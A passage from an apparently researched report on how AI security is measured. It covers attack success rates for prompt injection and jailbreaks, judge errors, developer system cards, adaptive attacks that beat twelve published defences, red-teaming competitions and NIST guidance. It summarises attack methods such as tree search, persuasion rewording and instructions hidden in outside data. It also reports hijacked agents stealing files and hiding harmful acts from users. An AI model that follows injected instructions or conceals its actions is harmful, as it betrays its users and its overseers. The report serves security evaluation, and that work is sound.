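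Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a prompt injection test run by Gray Swan, the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If all the targets were equally easy to attack, the formula would give 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is close, but 99 per cent for 100, so some targets evidently resisted much better than others.

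An average attack success rate also gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. In CAISI's test, file theft had a low success rate, but a single success would be a disaster for the user. The attack using a malicious script often worked and could do great damage by enabling other attacks.

Suppose a test tries two attacks on each of two agents. One attack makes the agent send an email, and the other makes it steal files. On the first agent, the email attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the theft attack never succeeds. On the second, the email attack never succeeds and the theft attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The average success rates are 25 per cent and 5 per cent, so the second agent looks five times as secure. But if the email costs the user $1 and the theft costs $100,000, one attempt at each attack would cost the first agent's user 50 cents on average and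 the second agent's user $10,000.

Testers can avoid this by publishing a rate for each task and highlighting the worst, as biometric laboratories do with different types of fake fingerprint. A weighted average would also account for how serious each kind of harm is, but someone would have to set the weights, which depend on who is using the agent.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can make two kinds of error: missing a harmful answer, or flagging a harmless one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the rate a tester can expect to report is

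expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is again the true probability of success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems whose safeguards fail equally often. The judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each, but it makes different errors:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks the judge recognises (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
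| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less secure, though the two systems differ only in how accurately the judge classifies their answers. Using the same judge for every model is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and neither is knowing the judge's overall accuracy.

Judges make this kind of error in practice. One team cited by Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that its judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. When a rule-based judge marked the answers, the same team's jailbreak succeeded 24 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the models' order.

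Some jailbreaks add meaningless strings of characters to a request. These strings may lead a model to produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for compliance, which would make the measured attack success rate too high.

If testers measure both error rates for each model, they can work backwards to the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50 per cent for both systems in the table. However, it requires people to label a sample of answers from every model, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

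False positives matter most when real successes are rare. The judge that FAR.AI used for its leaderboard wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of harmless answers. This hardly affects a search for jailbreaks that work on 75 per cent of requests. But with the same judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would show an attack success rate of about 2 per cent. False positives are less of a problem in hijacking tests, where a program can often check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

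Testers can reduce false positives by using several judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. An earlier version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), used three judges and a majority vote.

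The size of a judging panel and the number of votes it requires affect the measured attack success rate. If each judge independently flagged 10 per cent of harmless answers and 90 per cent of harmful ones, a panel requiring two votes out of three would flag 2.8 per cent of the harmless answers and 97 per cent of the harmful ones. Requiring four votes out of five would reduce those figures to 0.05 per cent and 92 per cent. In practice, AI judges probably make some of the same mistakes, so a panel helps less than this calculation suggests. The panels in this study reviewed only answers that an initial check had counted as successes, so they could remove false alarms but could not recover successes the check had missed.

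### Requests that break no rule

A judge might correctly recognise that a model has complied with a request even though the request was harmless. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, models answered between 31 and 52 per cent of them overall, and 80 to 94 per cent in some categories.

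That result is less alarming given what the requests were. The adult content category includes a request for dating app tips and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues think no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid answering these.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied when Chu and colleagues did their study. Complying would clearly have violated the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, such as help to build a system for political lobbying, so the model could say yes without doing it. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks achieved their highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80 per cent, in this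 category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues rightly call that conclusion misleading, since complying with most of the requests would not clearly have broken the ban.

Comparisons between categories have a further weakness, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. If one category's requests were easier to get a model to comply with, the model would appear weaker there even if its safeguards were equally good in every category. One solution would be to sample the harmful requests that users send. The results would show how often the model complies in everyday use, but not how well it would resist a rare and determined attacker.

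### What developers publish about prompt injection

AI companies usually publish attack success rates in a system card, a document about the tests they ran on a new model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both included results for prompt injection. The Anthropic figures here are for models without their dedicated defences against prompt injection:

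| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% after 1 attempt, 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 |
| Coding test, 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts; at least one success in 31 scenarios |
| Coding test, 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% of attempts; at least one success in 27 scenarios |
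| OpenAI's own automated test | GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% "defender success" per query, or 0.21% attack success |

Even within Anthropic's card, which model does better depends on the test. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but does worse in the coding test. The two tests simulate very different attackers. The benchmark uses 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. In the coding test, an automated attacker had already practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the target in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. The choice of attacks can make a large difference. In CAISI's test, the success rate rose from 11 to 81 per cent when the testers designed attacks for the particular model.

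Figures from different dates are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two cards, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers began to include fallbacks, in which a filter passes a risky request to an older model.

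The September figure for Fable 5.1 partly measures another model, because some runs fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. In coding scenarios, this happened in roughly half the runs. The fallback made little difference on this benchmark, where attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs with it and four times in 5,471 without it. The headline figure of 0.1 per cent for one attempt therefore seems to be based on five successes.

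We can't tell from OpenAI's 0.21 per cent and Anthropic's 0.1 per cent which model is harder to hijack, because the attacks and scenarios were different. OpenAI's test relied on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models to resist such attacks, so the model may resist GPT-Red better than it would other attackers. OpenAI's figure is also an average per query. By the limits given earlier, the attack success rate after 100 independent attempts could be anywhere between 0.21 and 19 per cent. For jailbreaks, OpenAI does report how results change with the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

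Gray Swan's benchmark offers a better basis for comparison because it gives the same attacks to models from several companies. Anthropic reports that the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and that most of the others fell between 24 and 53 per cent. The conditions were not quite equal, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with filters and fallbacks but, as far as Anthropic knows, tested the others through their public interfaces, which may have extra safeguards. Anthropic left out models that were targets in the competitions, which tend to do worse because contestants tailored attacks to them. A gap between rates of 1 and 24 per cent is probably too large for the unequal conditions to explain, but a gap of a point or two would mean little.

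Low single-attempt success rates understate the risk of prompt injection because an attacker can try many times. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At OpenAI's average rate, about two of the thousand agents would follow its instructions.

A measured rate of zero also leaves uncertainty about the true rate. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its unbroken models, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent. That calculation assumes the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents face, which they were not, so the uncertainty is greater.

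Results from one kind of agent don't carry over to another. The technology news site VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and after 200 attempts the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newer model, had a rate of 9.26 per cent, compared with zero for Opus 4.6 in coding. A stronger attacker is a likelier explanation for that difference than much weaker resistance to injections.

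Developers differ in how much they publish. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent and for different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for one kind and Google published no prompt injection results. OpenAI has since retired the test behind that score because recent models did too well on it. The reason is sensible, but buyers can't compare results from one model to the next.

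### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

NIST has published two documents in 2026 that bear on these problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models automatically. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January and accepted comments until 31 March, but does not appear to have published a final version. The draft mainly addresses measuring what models can do, though many of its practices also apply to measuring how well they resist attacks.

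NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains the central distinction in AI 800-3, a finished report on statistics that came out on 19 February. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that set. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ in general.

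In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in 27 against Opus 5. If the scenarios were a random sample of coding tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 62 to 88 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 52 to 80 per cent for Opus 5. A difference of four scenarios is too small to show which model attackers would break more often on coding tasks in general. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario, so the results are precise for these 40 scenarios, but only testing more scenarios would show how typical they are.

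NIST also recommends a type of statistical model, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. For a security test, "ability" would become the strength of the attack against a given system, and "difficulty" how hard each goal is to achieve. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It usually gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, at the price of more assumptions about the data.

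The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which a tester needs to predict the effect of repeated attempts. The models in NIST's study scored about 83 per cent on both reading simple tables and spotting logical fallacies. They tended to get each table question either always right or always wrong, but their answers to the same fallacy question varied more. If two kinds of attack had the same average success rate but differed in this way, an attacker would gain more from repeating the less consistent kind.

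Neither document was written for security testing, and newer guidance still does not cover it. The latest draft from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) is about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes the draft, which is open for comments until 22 February 2027. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from NAAIMES, a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. That guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) explicitly excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards.

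### What a standard definition would have to fix

A standard could make attack success rates comparable by settling these points:

1. **The goals.** Testers would draw them from a published population, check each one against a written rule that it breaks, and group them by severity.
2. **The system.** The result would name the model version, the filters, any fallback model and the reasoning settings. Gray Swan had to correct earlier results for Claude 5 models because runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking after a change in the default settings.
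3. **The attacker.** The standard would state what the attacker knows, whether the attacker sees the system's responses, and whether the attacker has practised on the same scenarios.
4. **The count.** Testers would report the share of goals achieved after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using the same numbers for every product.
5. **The judge.** Testers would measure both of its error rates for each system and each type of attack. To be 95 per cent confident that a judge flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless answers, they would need about 3,000 such answers without a single false alarm.
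6. **The report.** It would give the result for each type of goal alongside the average, with a confidence interval for the whole population of goals.

In a hypothetical test, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded in 20 of 400 email scenarios, or 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 8 per cent. The highest success rate was 11 per cent, for stealing files. A buyer could compare a result reported this way with the same test of a rival product.

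The committee's hardest choice would be the number of attempts. An attacker who must open a new account after every few failures may get ten attempts, while one who emails strangers may get a million. Like the tool coefficients for safes, this choice could change which product ranks higher.

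## Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many tests of AI safeguards use a fixed list of attacks, so that every product faces the same inputs. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat. They work very well in cryptography but much less well for AI, because an attacker who is refused can try something that isn't on the list.

### Tests with known answers

Since 1995, NIST and the Canadian government have run a programme that checks whether products carry out encryption correctly. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, a test of a chip that uses AES, for example, has four steps:

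1. The vendor states what the chip supports, such as the key lengths it accepts.
2. NIST's server generates inputs to match.
3. The chip processes the inputs and returns its outputs.
4. The server checks whether the outputs are right.

NIST never receives the chip. Vendors can practise on a free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the server for certification. NIST also publishes known-answer tests, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs, so developers can check their work informally.

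A short list of inputs can test a cipher well because a mistake in a cipher usually makes a large share of its outputs wrong. AES replaces bytes using a table of 256 entries, and encrypting one 16-byte block with a new 128-bit key takes 200 lookups. If a programmer mistypes one entry, the chance that a random encryption never uses it is (255/256)²⁰⁰, or about 46 per cent, so more than half of the outputs will be wrong. The chance that twenty random tests all miss the mistake is about one in six million.

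Fixed tests can miss rarer mistakes. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement of Test Vectors used in Cryptographic Algorithm Validation*, Simos, Mekesis and colleagues checked whether NIST's sets of test inputs included every combination of values for any two, three or four input settings. Some sets did not, so the researchers generated missing combinations and ran the larger sets on popular AES software. A programming mistake does not change while testers look for it, so adding inputs steadily makes the tests more complete.

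A pass shows that the chip computes AES, but not that AES is hard to break. A flawless implementation of HAWK would still have passed this kind of test on the day Anthropic published its attack on HAWK. The evidence that AES is hard to break is that NIST chose it in an open competition in 2000 and cryptographers have been attacking it in public ever since.

The chip may also have faults that have nothing to do with AES, so NIST treats algorithm validation as necessary but not sufficient for validating a cryptographic module under FIPS 140. Common Criteria evaluators also search each product for weaknesses. According to a guide from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, they search public sources for known flaws, study the product's documentation, hypothesize where other flaws might be, and then run penetration tests. The test is adaptive because the evaluators choose what to try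 next based on what they have found.

According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators need not test for vulnerabilities that could be exploited only by an attacker with a higher attack potential than the evaluation assumes. They classify any they notice as residual vulnerabilities.

Buyers of cryptographic products therefore rely on three things. A fixed test checks the implementation, the algorithm has withstood many years of public attack, and evaluators look for other flaws in the product. Nothing like this exists for AI. A model's weights are both the algorithm and its implementation, and outsiders may have had only weeks to attack a new release. There is also no complete table of right answers to test against. A model's refusal of one request is poor evidence that it will refuse the same request in other words, whereas a correct AES output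 is good evidence that the next one will be correct.

### From 11 to 81 per cent

CAISI's hijacking tests in AgentDojo show how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had looked like a success for its developer because it was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's own attacks and had improved greatly on its previous version.

CAISI then attacked it with help from red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute. They developed new attacks against the agent as it worked on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then measured the results on office tasks they had held out of development. Otherwise, an attack might have scored well only because it suited the wording of a particular task.

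The strongest attack from the old list succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The team developed the new attacks only in AgentDojo's office environment, but the attacks also worked in the other three. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the setting an agent works in.

The experiment covered one model, which is now two years old, so the 81 per cent result is no guide to current agents. But the old list would have understated this agent's weakness by a factor of seven, and a buyer who saw only the 11 per cent result could not have known that.

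Fixed lists also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the results to be informative. OpenAI built GPT-Red because red teaming by people was too slow to keep up.

### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

Researchers who invent a defence usually test it themselves, often against attacks others have already published. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran new attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

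The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches. In each, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores how the system responds and uses the promising attacks to propose better ones. For each defence, the team chose the kind of search that seemed most likely to work.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
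| Instructions (3 defences) | Extra wording tells the model what to trust or refuse | Above 95% against all three |
| Training (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate detector looks for attacks | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | A secret test looks for signs that an input has taken over the model | Bypassed one in every case; 95% against the other |

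AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against one of the trained defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. For two of the defences that rely on instructions, the success rate rose from as little as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent on the same framework. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an AI judge can't explain the difference.

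Nasr and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the defences, since they tested each one largely as its inventors had. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. This is a reasonable way to refute a claim of robustness, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes, which is the most useful number for a buyer. A filter that delays an attacker by a week may be well worth having. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited but useful defence against unsophisticated attackers.

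One of their results gives a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. The hidden check in the last row of the table was beaten by 76 per cent of attacks when the search had no explicit knowledge of the defence, and by 95 per cent when it had full details. The smart card table gives points for this kind of knowledge, but it made fairly little difference here.

People also attacked some of the defences in an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. A laboratory relying only on automated search would therefore have missed weaknesses that people could find. The result doesn't show that a typical red-teamer beats the program, because it compares one program with the combined efforts of many people.

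### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) tested the same three Anthropic models with both fixed and adaptive attacks. Its study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gives separate results for four kinds of automated attack. Fixed obfuscation disguises every request in the same few ways. Persuasion rewrites each request once, without feedback from the target. In iterative refinement and tree search, an attacking model uses the target's answers to revise its attempts.

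| Attack | Uses the model's answers? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (some categories only) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Measured per request, tree search was at least eight times as effective as fixed obfuscation on Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times as effective on Fable 5. The table makes the advantage on Opus 4.8 look like 50 times because its two percentages count different things. AI4I disguised each of 7,826 requests in six ways and counted every disguised version as a separate attempt, but it counted a whole tree search, which can send many prompts, as one attempt. On Opus 4.8, the disguised versions succeeded 80 times in all, so obfuscation worked on at most 1.0 per cent of the requests.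 The Fable 5 figure comes from the same calculation.

The persuasion results complicate the case for adaptive testing. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewording with no feedback did almost as well as a full tree search. And more than half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at their first step, when they had little feedback to learn from. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing something new for each request, and less from studying refusals. A test could include new rewordings with fairly little effort, since it wouldn't need a long search.

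Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and did worst on the two attacks that all three faced, with a combined attack success rate of 8.2 per cent against 2.7 for Fable 5. AI4I had switched to a different attacking model by the time it tested Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the gap. Refusals also affect the comparison, because Fable 5 returned no answer to 44 per cent of the attempts in these two attacks. When it did answer, tree search succeeded against it about as often as against Opus 4.8, roughly 10 per cent of the time.

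FAR.AI's fixed combinations had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but tree search, working on one request at a time, got the model to give forbidden answers to 393 requests.

### Competitions as a test method

In a public competition, hundreds of people attack the same systems for prize money and adapt as they go. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries, especially now that models resist the well-known attacks.

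Gray Swan has run the largest ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of two on agents, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

| | Held in spring 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
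| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its stated policy | Usually, the agent did the harmful act and hid it from the user |

In 2025, participants broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct requests. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that the participants had not attacked. Most models broke their policies in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

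Participants in the second competition also broke every model at least once, but their success rates differed widely between models. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably more secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for instance, had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks worked nearly twice as often on Gemini.

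Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 scenarios, whereas in the spring competition every model had failed in every scenario. Some of this difference is probably progress, but each model in the second competition faced about a quarter as many attempts on average, and the attackers usually also had to hide what they had done. About one attempt in thirty succeeded in each competition, which must be largely a coincidence given how much the models, rules and participants differed.

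Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates from 44 to 81 per cent. Attacks taken from weak models rarely worked on strong ones, and none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A committee that wants a fixed list should therefore collect attacks that have broken the most secure products, because a strong model could get a perfect score against attacks collected from weak ones, and that score would be little evidence of its security.

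The ranking also changed when the attacks were no longer live. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break in the competition, but in the rerun, attacks succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against both Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova Premier, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini.

### What a competition cannot standardise

A competition's organisers can fix the scenarios, the rules and the judge. In the second competition, Gray Swan also hid the models' names and randomised their order for each participant, so that nobody could target a famous model. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear link to the success rate. The ranking of the models within this competition is therefore fairly trustworthy.

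The skill and effort of the attackers are much harder to hold constant. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and when to give up, and a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. For several models, successful attacks started to become more frequent at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a good strategy and reused it. If the organisers had stopped at 4,000 attempts, those models would have looked more secure.

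Reused ideas also make it hard to count attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a participant could change a few words and count the result as a new attack. They found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain many repeats of the same attack. Counting the distinct ideas that worked would be more useful than counting successes, if judges could agree on what makes two ideas distinct.

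The attackers in the second competition also had information that a real attacker would usually have to discover. They could read the whole conversation before placing their instructions, and they knew which action the agent had to take. But they had only one turn in which to succeed and couldn't respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues regard the attack success rates they report as an upper limit for attacks of that kind and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

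Results from different rounds are not comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists several further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. New scenarios keep the test from becoming outdated, but they also mean that one model's score in April can't be compared with another's in August. The attackers' incentives change as well. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the October 2026 competition offered $300,000, more than seven times the prize money of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

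The supply of attackers may also be a problem. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If such people leave, attack success rates will fall even if the models stay the same.

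Competitions are therefore better for discovering attacks than for grading products. A security test standard could use them to update a list of known attacks that every product should withstand first. A laboratory would then attack the products that pass, using a stated amount of time and computing. This would resemble a Common Criteria evaluation, in which evaluators search for publicly known flaws before attempting their own attacks. The second stage would cost more, and its results would vary more between laboratories, but without it the certificate would cover only attackers who use known attacks.

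### Proof for image classifiers

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Researchers have produced such proofs for image classifiers, which label what is in a picture. They call the result certified robustness. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the best-known version, randomised smoothing, in 2019.

The method makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to each. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins. Because the noise already blurs the picture, a small deliberate change can shift the vote only slightly. If the winning label has a large enough lead, no change smaller than a certain size R can alter the result:

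R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the winning label's share of the vote and p₂ is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 84 per cent of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 16 per cent "speed limit", then R = 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5.

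The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture, where each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The guarantee covers every change within that limit, however the attacker chooses it. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the vote shares from a finite number of copies, and using more copies can make it very small.

The limit of 0.5 is tiny. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over all of them could alter each by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A sticker that covered 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2 per cent of the picture, and changed each colour value there by 0.5 would make a change of size 8.7. That is 17 times the limit, so the proof gives no protection against it.

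Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could certify the correct label against changes of up to 0.5 for only 49 per cent of the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Adding more noise raises that limit but makes the classifier less accurate.

Certified robustness is about as precise as a security claim can be, because it specifies exactly which changes it covers. It is hard to extend to jailbreaks because nobody has a good measure of the distance between two requests. The number of changed words is a poor measure, since adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it. A jailbreak also doesn't have to resemble any particular text, so a guarantee for small changes would not cover most of the attacker's options.

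### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails (rules and filters that block forbidden prompts) can be robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents the proof, which adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

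Vassilev first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer. He represents the guardrails as a checker, C. Given a statement T and a proposed proof p, the checker returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that it can never confirm:

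C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The proof runs as follows:

1. Let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". In other words, x has no short description.
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, and then outputs that x.
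4. This program is short. It has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. If n is a million, the number takes only 20 bits.
5. If the program ever finished, it would output a prompt that no program so short can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though T is often true.

T concerns how complex a prompt is, which a filter does not need to measure. Showing that an attack gets through would require a harmful prompt that the guardrails fail to block, and the argument does not produce one. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

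This conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem applies even to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, and no harmful prompt gets past that one. Such a guardrail would be useless, since the real difficulty is to block harmful prompts while letting useful ones through, but the proof doesn't involve usefulness. Real filters can also block prompts that might be harmful, without proof that they are.

Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, though far too large to test them all. In principle, a table could list the right verdict for each one, so the obstacle is the table's size rather than a limit of logic. The finite proof is also weak if short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, because T is then false, and the checker's failure to confirm a false statement is no limitation.

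Cryptographers have a similar difficulty with computer-checked proofs. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that these proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, which often takes a human expert to judge.

Vassilev may well be right that no fixed set of guardrails will stop every attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which is better evidence for this than the theorem. His advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover when an attack succeeds is also sound without the theorem.

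As Vassilev notes, the proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works. It also does not estimate how many such prompts exist or how much effort it takes to find one. In NIST's announcement, he describes the goal as a state in which finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. To find out whether a product has reached that state, someone still has to attack the product and record the effort.

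## How pass marks are set in body armour and biometrics

A pass mark is the level of resistance to attack that a product must show in testing. The committees behind the standards for body armour and biometric readers have published their pass marks and much of their reasoning. They based the pass marks on medical evidence, statistics and what manufacturers could achieve at the time.

### Shooting at a vest

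A police force buying vests can see how much of the body they cover, but the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in a report on an earlier standard that buyers cannot see whether a vest will stop a particular bullet. The current American standard, number 0101.07, is *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2023), published by the National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice. It has two levels for soft vests that stop handgun bullets, HG1 and HG2, and three for hard plates that stop rifle bullets, RF1 to RF3. A separate document lists the bullets and their speeds, so the Institute can change the ammunition without rewriting the test.

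For a flat soft vest, the test runs as follows:

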